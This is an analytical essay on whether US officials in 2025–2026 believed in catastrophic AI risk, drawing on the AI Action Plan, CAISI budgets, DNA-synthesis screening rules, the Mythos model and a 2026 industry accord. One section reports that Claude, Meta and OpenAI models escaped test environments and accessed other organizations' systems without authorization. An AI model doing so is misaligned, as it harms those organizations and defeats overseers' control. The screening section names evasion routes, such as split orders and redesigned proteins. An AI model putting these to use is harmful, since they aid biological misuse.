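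The drafters didn't say how many people such a pathogen might kill. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (Hopkins, 2025) urged CAISI to concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic, because testing for every biological harm would be expensive and could shift attention to smaller dangers. The Plan doesn't specify whether CAISI should do so. An official could therefore agree with the Plan's warning about pathogens while expecting nothing worse than a small local attack.

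The AI Action Plan justifies its research measures differently. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", so their behaviour is hard to predict, and that this makes the systems hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. It also recommends that agencies hold a hackathon in which American academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

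None of these passages mentions loss of control, though one uses the phrase "AI control systems". AI safety researchers use "AI control" to mean methods of preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to, and Ball, who followed their debates, probably knew that meaning. But a general who only wants a drone to follow orders would support the same research, and the Plan's stated reason for it is closer to the general's than to the safety researchers'.

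### How DNA-order screening works

Biologists can type the genetic sequence they want into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Some now print it in their own laboratories on a benchtop synthesizer. Screening is meant to stop someone from obtaining the genes of a dangerous virus in this way. A typical check has four steps:

1. The supplier's software compares each stretch of the order with databases of known sequences. Under the 2024 framework, each stretch was 200 nucleotides long, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. (A nucleotide is one letter of the genetic code.)
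2. If the closest match comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags a "sequence of concern". It can ignore stretches that also occur in unregulated organisms, because dangerous and harmless microbes share many genes.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.
4. If the supplier still has doubts, it should refuse the order and report it.

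A customer can try to evade screening by splitting an order among several companies, so that none sees enough of the sequence to recognize it. As Hopkins points out, the 2024 framework did not fully deal with this problem, and the Plan's data-sharing proposal was meant to help. People can also use AI to design proteins that resemble dangerous ones but have unfamiliar sequences, and software that looks for close matches may miss them.

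Nucleic acid screening works wherever the attacker got the recipe, so someone can support it without having any view about AI. Private companies began working on safeguards after scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The health department issued the first comprehensive federal guidance in 2010, long before chatbots were a concern. The Plan gives AI as a reason for stronger screening, but most of its screening proposals would make sense without that reason.

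### What changed from Biden's policy

The Biden administration's screening rule came from its 2023 AI order. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) made federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that followed it. But the government largely relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticized this and asked for outside assessors to test how well the screening worked.

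The table compares what the two administrations put on paper.

| Measure | Under Biden | In the Action Plan | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers report on training, security and red-team results | Compulsory for the largest models | No such duty | Dropped |
| Government tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks | Included in a national security memorandum | CAISI to lead, in partnership with developers | Kept |
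| Loss of control | Named in the AI order's definition of risky models | Not named, though research on control might help | Weakened |
| DNA screening for federally funded research | Required, with suppliers vouching for themselves | Required, with enforcement and data sharing | Strengthened |
| Research on safety and security | Part of the 2023 research plan | Programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Kept, with a military justification |
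| Checks on foreign AI models | Less prominent | A main task for CAISI | Strengthened |

The administration dropped the reporting requirement for AI companies but strengthened the requirements for biology laboratories and DNA suppliers. Both partly protected against AI-aided bioweapons, since the AI companies' reports had to cover any tests for that danger.

The narrowed-risk explanation can't on its own account for dropping those reports. An official who accepted the danger of bioweapons but rejected loss of control should have wanted to keep them, or at least the biological part. Officials must have had another reason, most likely that they didn't want to burden AI developers during a race with China. The drafters also complained that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". They were objecting at least partly to the regulation that might have followed, which was a reason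 to remove even a light duty.

An official might also doubt the remedy, thinking that companies would describe their own tests too favourably and that CAISI would learn more by testing the models itself. But CAISI needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and the Plan doesn't explain what should happen if a developer refuses.

### How Ball wrote the Plan

Dean Ball told Statecraft that OSTP "held the pen" on the Plan and that he personally held it for most of the process. Agencies often ask for conflicting changes, and the person holding the pen decides between them. By late April 2025 he had a draft about 75% similar to the version published in July. He had done most of the research before he joined the White House.

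Ball didn't want the whole government commenting on everything, so he divided the text. Each agency received the groups of recommendations that mentioned or concerned it, with the paragraph introducing each group. The Commerce Department saw nearly all of the Plan because its name comes up so often. Ball described this as 20 or perhaps 40 clearance processes running in parallel. White House offices got the full text about a month before publication. Agencies got the full text at the very end, and Ball asked them to approve only the parts relevant to them.

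An agency that cleared a passage agreed to the task in it, but didn't necessarily accept the claim about danger that came before the task. NIST's managers, for example, could welcome a recommendation that gave their agency more to do whether or not they expected AI to help anyone build a weapon.

The Plan's recommendations, more than 90 in all, were also not binding. Ball pointed out that the Plan contains no "shalls" and called it a "should" document. Agencies could carry out the recommendations with the legal powers and budgets they already had. An official who thought the biosecurity passage was overblown therefore had little reason to oppose it.

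The text is therefore strongest as evidence of what Ball believed, or of what he thought his colleagues would accept. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the introduction, which Chiang reproduces and which gives the objective as "the President's vision of global AI dominance". They presumably read the warnings and didn't object enough to have them removed. This is mildly surprising for Sacks, who was saying within a few weeks that the doomers were wrong.

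Some passages in the Plan may have started outside government, and may record the beliefs of biosecurity experts who have never worked for Trump. In its advice to the drafters, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the administration to keep the DNA-screening framework and to have the AI Safety Institute "or its equivalent" develop biosecurity tests for AI models. Both ideas are in the Plan, and Hopkins, who works at the centre, counts them among its main recommendations. Ball found a small number of the public comments on the Plan extremely useful.

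The screening measure is more likely than the others to reflect Trump's own position, because on 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, directing OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 framework. But the order was about the safety of biological research in general, so it doesn't show that he was worried about AI.

### Other reasons to keep a safeguard

Officials could have kept these measures for several reasons other than a belief in catastrophic AI risk, so the measures don't prove that officials still believed in the risk and had only ranked it lower.

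The simplest explanation for keeping these measures is their low cost. An official who has sharply lowered their estimate of a risk may still keep a cheap safeguard, and a recommendation with no new funding costs very little.

Coalition-building may also explain why the plan includes DNA synthesis screening. Ball advised anyone trying to influence policy to look for ideas that "get different people rowing in the same direction", and screening is one of those. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes screening's political momentum partly to a rare alignment of national security concerns in both parties with an industry that wants rules. A rule that binds everyone helps companies that screen carefully, because they have to compete with companies that save money by not screening. An official who did not fear AI-aided pandemics might therefore include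 screening because it had broad support and little opposition.

Agencies' existing work explains part of the text. NIST already had staff working on DNA screening, and CAISI had inherited the job of testing models. But the drafters also changed what they inherited. They recommended enforcing DNA screening, where Biden had relied on suppliers' assurances. Elsewhere in the Plan, they told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risk. Since they were willing to delete that much inherited material, they could also have deleted the warnings about weapons.

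Competition with China is another reason to test American models. The AI Action Plan predicts that the risks in those models will be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". An official who cared only about China would want that preview, but only if they thought the dangerous capabilities might be real, so this motive is hard to reconcile with complete disbelief in misuse. It also doesn't explain why an American university should have to buy its DNA from a supplier that screens orders.

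The remaining explanation, narrowed risk, fits the dangers named in the Plan well. The Plan took an expensive approach to bioweapons, at least for laboratories and suppliers, but did not ask CAISI to test whether a model could evade its developers' control. Adding such a test to the ones CAISI was already running would probably have cost little. One would expect these choices from officials who accepted the danger of bioweapons and rejected the danger of a model evading control. One would also expect them from officials who shared Kratsios's low opinion of existing tests, though that opinion would have been a reason to hesitate over the tests for weapons risks too.

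Some of these explanations are incomplete. Neither inertia nor competition with China explains the tougher DNA screening, and narrowed risk doesn't explain why the reporting duty disappeared. Either low cost or coalition-building could have kept every one of these measures in the Plan, even if no official thought a catastrophe was likely. But it's unlikely that everyone with power over the draft thought AI-aided weapons were a fantasy, because one determined sceptic in the right office could probably have had the warnings cut.

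The Plan also contains evidence that officials did not strongly fear misuse. It encourages open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, and describes the decision to release one as "fundamentally up to the developer". It recommends testing for weapons risks but doesn't name a result that should stop a release. An official who thought the next generation of models had, say, a one in ten chance of enabling a pandemic would surely have wanted to discuss when to stop one.

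### CAISI's budget and output

Funding is better evidence than text, because officials have to take the money from something else they want. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount was a maximum, since Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress as giving NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI work and CAISI "up to" $10 million of it.

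IFP, a think tank that favours a larger CAISI, estimated the cost of each task assigned by the Plan and by Lutnick. It counted about $15 million available for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The table lists this amount alongside other figures.

| CAISI's annual funding | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | $10 million |
| Available in 2026 with the loan | About $15 million |
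| House bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal version | $26 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27–28 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its Action Plan tasks | $84 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of what it needs | Close to $100 million |

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors, but testing frontier models requires a lot of computing. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that Britain spends on its testing institute.

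The shortage probably affects the work closest to loss of control first. IFP assumed that a minimal CAISI would run basic tests for cyber and weapons risks but could not collaborate with DARPA or hold hackathons, which were the Plan's main proposals for research on control and interpretability. If CAISI receives the amount requested for 2027, it may be unable to do its share of this work, although DARPA could go ahead with other partners.

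The 2027 request still counts in the administration's favour, because the administration protected CAISI while seeking to cut most of NIST's other laboratory work. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows CAISI's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million while total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes falls from $844 million to $729 million. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos, so alarm about that model can't explain the increase.

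NIST said it needed the extra money to speed up innovation and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". That may be the real reason, or just the one most likely to win White House approval. Either way, the request is consistent with an official valuing CAISI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

The previous year's request was much worse for the Plan. NIST (2025) asked Congress for $831.9 million for 2026, a cut of about $628 million, only weeks before the Plan gave it and CAISI a long list of new tasks. Congress refused and provided $1.85 billion. The proposed cut applied to the whole agency, so, like Trump's bulk cancellation of Biden's orders, it is weak evidence of what officials thought about AI risk. But someone who was very frightened of AI-aided bioweapons would have tried to protect the agency that was supposed to test for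 them, and if anyone did try, they failed to keep the cut out of the request.

CAISI's output is harder to judge than its budget. Its best-known public work is its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which fits the interest in foreign competition. It can also test American models privately under voluntary agreements, including those it signed in 2026, so a count of published evaluations would understate its work. Even so, IFP concluded in 2026 that the job of tracking AI progress and advising policymakers with enough speed and technical skill "largely doesn't exist" in government.

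Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said it was hard to recruit people who could earn far more at an AI company, and he called testing and evaluation "important work". In January he had complained that people were overemphasizing tests of frontier models. But by July Mythos had changed the debate, so what he told the committee is weak evidence of what he thought when the Plan came out.

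### The late DNA-screening rules

On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the Biden administration's 2024 screening framework within 90 days. The framework had taken effect six days earlier, on 29 April, according to Rutgers. Trump's order, as quoted by Rutgers, called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening "to minimize the risk of misuse".

OSTP missed the 3 August 2025 deadline by 15 months. On 24 June 2026, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Kratsios that more than 400 days had passed and it was unclear whether a new framework existed. He quoted an open letter from that month in which researchers and AI executives warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". Legis1 (2026) reported that by mid-July the Congressional Research Service still couldn't determine whether OSTP had finished.

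The White House finally issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. It is considerably tougher than Biden's, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a non-profit's summary:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, and keep records for at least eight years.
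- A new benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will attack the screening systems to see whether they work, where Biden's framework had relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.
- Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

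A five-year funding ban would ruin many research institutions, so the policy is no longer merely symbolic. It is the best evidence from after the Plan's release that the administration took biological misuse seriously. But laboratories and suppliers bear most of the burden, and an administration already in conflict with several universities may not have given that much weight. The policy also came after a year and a half of progress in AI, so it doesn't show how worried officials were in May 2025.

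The policy has gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes what biosecurity experts told the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought an attacker could still combine short fragments bought from different suppliers. The Plan's data-sharing proposal was meant to solve a similar problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for synthesizers cover only new machines. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, because the government enforces it through research grants. Extending the rules to them would probably take an act of Congress, and both chambers have bipartisan bills.

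Fifteen months is a long delay for a measure that the president had ordered and the Plan had endorsed, but it does not necessarily show that officials were unworried about AI-aided bioweapons. The same order gave OSTP 120 days to replace the rules on dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that could make it deadlier or more contagious. This was probably the biological danger that most concerned the administration. Many Republicans blame such research for the Covid-19 pandemic, and the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, has described it as too risky to pursue. Yet the new policy, due on 2 September 2025, came out almost 11 months late, on 28 July 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

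The comparison makes a large difference to what the delay shows. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the responsible officials took AI-aided bioweapons seriously. The observer assumes that officials who did would be this late 30% of the time, and officials who didn't would be this late 80% of the time. The delay then raises the probability that they didn't take the danger seriously from 50% to about 73%. After seeing the gain-of-function policy, the observer might decide that OSTP is late with most things and raise the 30% to 70%. The delay then raises the probability only to about 53%. (The percentages are invented.)

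OSTP had good reasons to be slow. Ball told Statecraft that it had perhaps 25 or 30 staff when he left in August 2025, and he had heard that Biden's OSTP had about 150. A few weeks after Trump gave OSTP the two biosecurity deadlines, Rubio reorganized the National Security Council, in late May 2025, and much of its technology work passed to OSTP. Ball was working on the Action Plan at the time. He thought the smaller office achieved considerably more than Biden's had, but he said that implementing the Plan would be harder than writing it. He left partly because he didn't think implementation was his main strength.

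DNA screening may have taken four months longer because it was a lower priority, or just because it was harder. Software has to recognize dangerous sequences without blocking thousands of harmless orders, and somebody has to write the standards for it. NIST is now responsible for most of that work. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford is not certain the money will arrive. The administration is partly responsible for any lack of capacity, since it decided how many people OSTP should employ and how much to request for NIST. If NIST misses the 2027 date after the White House has again proposed to cut its budget, lack of capacity will be a much weaker excuse.

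## Did officials act differently when new evidence of danger arrived?

In 2026, officials received much stronger evidence that AI could be dangerous. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and over the summer several companies disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' computers. Officials' reactions partly indicate what they had believed in 2025, because the new evidence should have moved those who had doubted the danger more than those who had accepted it but ranked it below other concerns.

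To treat a change in policy as a change in estimates, an observer has to assume that:

- the evidence concerned a danger that officials had doubted
- it surprised the doubters more than it surprised people who already took the danger seriously
- officials' other aims, and the cost of pursuing safety, stayed about the same
- officials didn't also learn that safeguards worked better than they had thought
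- the same people were in charge before and after.

None of these assumptions fully held in 2026, and some failed badly.

### Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release. It offered the model to more than 40 organizations working on cybersecurity, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The organizations in Project Glasswing were supposed to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

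Senior officials reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI soon showed a model with similar abilities to a select group, so the danger no longer depended on what one company chose to release.

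The government also wanted Mythos for itself. Platformer reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft products. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. It cited security but also worried that Anthropic wouldn't have enough computing power left to serve the government, which Anthropic denied. Some officials were looking for a way around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which was keeping agencies from using its models.

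These officials clearly believed Mythos was powerful. But a government can want a good hacking tool, and want to keep it from others, without fearing a catastrophe.

### Government review before release

By early May, the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access but no power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines, according to CSIS.

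This idea was remarkable coming from an administration that had cancelled even a requirement to report test results. Newton explains it in Platformer by saying that officials learned from Mythos that AI safety concerns had been more than hand-wringing. If so, they had thought the risk was low and then raised their estimate.

At about the same time, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. These agreements are weaker evidence of a change of mind, because officials already had similar ones. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration kept those agreements, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says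 CAISI renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Mythos may have helped bring in the three new companies, but officials were expanding an existing programme.

### The order Trump wouldn't sign

On 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called the ceremony off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of why.

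Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China. Officials said that Sacks, who no longer worked at the White House, had called Trump that morning without telling anyone. He reportedly passed on the industry's worries that voluntary review could become licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead.

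Both men's stated objections were about the safeguard's drawbacks. Neither said that Mythos was harmless or that a later model would be. This is some evidence that they considered the danger less important than the AI race, but an official who thought the danger was tiny would also have objected to the drawbacks. One anonymous source called the order "just something doomers wanted", which sounds more like disbelief, although the source may have been giving their own opinion rather than Trump's.

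The draft they objected to was mild. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, who had seen a leaked copy, developers could choose whether to give the government early access for 90 days. The draft already included a clause stating that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing. So whoever stopped the signing was objecting to a voluntary scheme, at a time when Mythos had made the need for one about as vivid as it could be without an actual disaster.

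### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the cancelled draft "nearly identical" to the signed order. The most important known change cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks won the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory.

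The text of the order is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it concerns the government's own defences, such as protecting federal networks and setting up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws. The part about frontier models works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
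2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting others.
3. If the model does cross it, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen their own security.

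"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a company could give the government one day and still be within the scheme. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

Trump conceded no more about danger in the June order than the White House had in 2025. The Action Plan had warned that frontier models "may pose novel national security risks". According to the June order, advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". If new evidence had ended officials' disbelief, one might expect stronger language, although the people who negotiated the text with Sacks may have removed it.

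The scheme may be tougher in practice than on paper. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalized the voluntary framework in August but hadn't published it. The following month, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Companies that depend on government goodwill may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. If Conner is right, officials moved further than the text of the order suggests, but outsiders can't check this while the framework stays secret.

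### The case that little changed

CSIS thought Mythos had done "very little" to change the administration's overall approach, and concluded that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, "still rule the roost". Its analysts thought the June order would probably make no practical difference to how developers dealt with the government. The major companies had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

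In the earlier example, new evidence persuaded the official who had doubted the danger to adopt the safeguard costing 10, but not the official who had accepted the danger and given it low weight. In 2026, officials considered and rejected a burdensome safeguard, mandatory review, and adopted a lighter one, which looks more like lowered priority than disbelief.

However, a doubter who was only partly persuaded would have done the same. Suppose Mythos raised such an official's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.9%. The benefit of the safeguard would rise from 5 to 9, still less than 10, so policy would not change even though the official's estimate had nearly doubled.

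CSIS's argument also applies to the administration's final decision, and the administration was divided. Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risk from frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed. Hassett's licensing idea was not adopted, but it is better evidence of his views than the order is, because he was proposing something that Trump and much of the industry opposed.

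### Other reasons for the reaction

Officials did respond to Mythos, though modestly. The main reason to doubt that this was a change of belief is that Mythos was evidence about cyberattacks, which officials had never dismissed. The Action Plan and CAISI's founding statement both named them, and Vance had worried aloud a year before about a world without cybersecurity. An official with a narrowed view of the risk could tighten policy on hacking in 2026 without changing their mind about whether people might lose control of AI.

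Mythos could still have changed officials' minds about when the danger would arrive. Someone who expected such a model in 2030 and saw it in 2026 had good reason to hurry. But their mistake would have been about timing, and many people who took cyber risk seriously in 2025 probably made it too.

Mythos also made giving defenders early access to models look more useful. Defenders who get a model before attackers have anything like it can use it to find and patch software flaws. People can't be protected as quickly against a virus designed with a model's help. An official who had doubted that early access would help could therefore support it after Project Glasswing without changing their estimate of the danger.

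Some of the people involved had also changed. Sacks left his post in March, a few weeks before the announcement, and Bessent became much more influential in AI policy after it. Talk of mandatory review spread while Sacks was gone, and the plan stalled on the morning he called. This suggests that it mattered a good deal who was talking to the president. But Sacks may not have been decisive, since Axios also reported that Trump himself was not keen on the May order.

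An official who cared only about votes also had more reason to act on AI in 2026 than in 2025. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 allies urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. CSIS noted that polls showed Americans wanted the government to regulate AI even if that slowed innovation, and the midterm elections were approaching. By autumn Trump's approval rating had fallen to record lows. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) reported a Quinnipiac University poll in which 74% of Americans lacked trust in AI executives.

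The table shows how quickly these complications weaken the test. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between lowered estimate and lowered priority, then sees the administration tighten its policy. Each row adds a complication to the one above. (The first two columns of percentages are invented.)

| What the observer assumes | Chance of tightening under lowered estimate | Chance of tightening under lowered priority | New probability of lowered estimate |
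| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the evidence changed | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Public pressure also rose | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| More worried officials also gained influence | 90% | 80% | 53% |

After accounting for all the complications, the observer has learned almost nothing. The same reasoning applies in reverse to CSIS's point. If pressure, personnel and evidence all pushed towards stronger rules and the administration still produced a voluntary 30-day scheme, something strong must have been holding it back. Trump's explanation was the race with China.

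### The summer's accidents

Starting in July, AI companies disclosed a different kind of evidence. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had also reached beyond test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

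We can learn more about loss of control from these accidents than from Mythos, because nobody had meant the models to attack real organizations. But the accidents were still much less serious than a model deliberately escaping its developers. A sceptic could blame badly configured tests, while someone already worried could see a small example of what they had predicted.

This was a fairer test of officials who had accepted the risk of misuse but doubted the risk of losing control of AI, because the evidence concerned loss of control. Their statements and policies then diverged.

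### What Trump said in September

On 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He said he was concerned that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it didn't win the AI race, and put the US lead over China at about a year.

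This is the clearest statement of disbelief that any of these officials had made. Trump was answering a direct question about the worst outcome, and the subject was hard to avoid that week. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing his company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

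Four days later Trump attacked the people giving such warnings. In posts quoted by Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, he made several claims:

- There was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and only China was happy about it.
- The government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies.
- The only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.
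- His administration had stopped AI people from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'".

When Trump spoke of a conspiracy, he was mainly attacking people's motives, though Edelson took him to mean that the warnings had no substance. Trump also argued that existing powers made new rules unnecessary, but if his administration had used them to stop people from doing bad things with AI, some people must have been doing or attempting such things. He may have meant that AI companies can misbehave but AI won't wipe anyone out, which is a coherent view and close to the narrowed-risk explanation.

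He also had reasons to overstate his confidence. He was due to host Xi Jinping that month, and admitting to any fear of AI might have weakened his position. He was also attacking Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for the race to slow down. Even so, he could have talked about winning without denying any concerns. An official who privately thought extinction was 5% likely would probably have answered more vaguely, as Kratsios did before Congress.

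### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, 15 days after those posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" had become his preferred name for AI, and he ordered agencies to use it that day.) According to Mascellino, the companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

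1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

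"Alignment" refers to whether a model's aims match what its developers intend, so the accord addresses loss of control more directly than the Action Plan or the June order. The table compares the accord with the earlier texts.

| | Draft order, May | Signed order, June | Accord, September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main dangers covered | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, alignment, unintended hacking |
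| Early access for government | 90 days | Up to 30 days | Not part of the four layers |
| Who judges the model | NSA-led process | NSA-led process | Company, outside auditor and board committee |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" |

The government took a smaller role as the range of dangers grew. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Consistent with his Paris speech, Vance said he preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

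Trump's view of the danger probably didn't change in those 15 days. The accord required little of him, and the companies had to do the work. Its language about alignment is the companies' professional vocabulary, so it may reflect what Anthropic or OpenAI believed. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump, whereas Amodei called the accord only "a start". Both could sign or praise the accord while disagreeing completely about the risk.

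Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the accord, on 4 October (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Clayton might let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). None of the Force's four leaders had signed or drafted the Action Plan, so the agenda they adopted is poor evidence that the people who wrote the 2025 policy had changed their minds.

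The Force first met on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force commissioned a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It also planned a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

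CAISI's founding list of risks in June 2025 didn't include model control. By October 2026, the government was asking for a report on it and telling companies to disclose accidents, much as Biden's order had told them to disclose tests. This is the best evidence that officials changed their beliefs in 2026, because the change in policy followed evidence about loss of control and concerned the same danger. But a government embarrassed by a series of break-ins might commission a report even if its officials' beliefs hadn't changed. The president's science advisers, whose council Sacks co-chairs, will write the report. Participants in the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg.

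### After the midterms

The administration kept the accord going after the midterms on 3 November, when it could have let it lapse. A month later, at a meeting Kratsios attended, the six companies agreed with the Force to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Continuing the accord after the election is modest evidence that some officials wanted the safeguards for their own sake, though Trump's approval rating was still low, which may have given them a political reason to continue.

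### Working back to 2025

Estimating what an official believed in 2025 requires starting from what the official believes now and removing the effect of the events of 2026. Suppose an official now puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. If those events were four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, the official's earlier estimate should have been about 0.5%. If they were only one and a half times as likely, it should have been about 1.3%. No official has given a current figure, and people disagree widely about how much the events should have changed anyone's estimate.

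Trump's views in 2025 are easier to infer, because he claimed to have no concerns about extinction even after Mythos, the accidents and the warnings from inside the companies. If these changed his estimate of the risk at all, they should have raised it, so he probably wasn't worried about extinction in 2025 either. This inference could be wrong if his views hardened in 2026 because the warnings had become a campaign issue and their best-known source was a company he disliked. It also doesn't show whether he had ever been worried, so even if he didn't believe in the risk in 2025, he may not have "stopped believing" in it.

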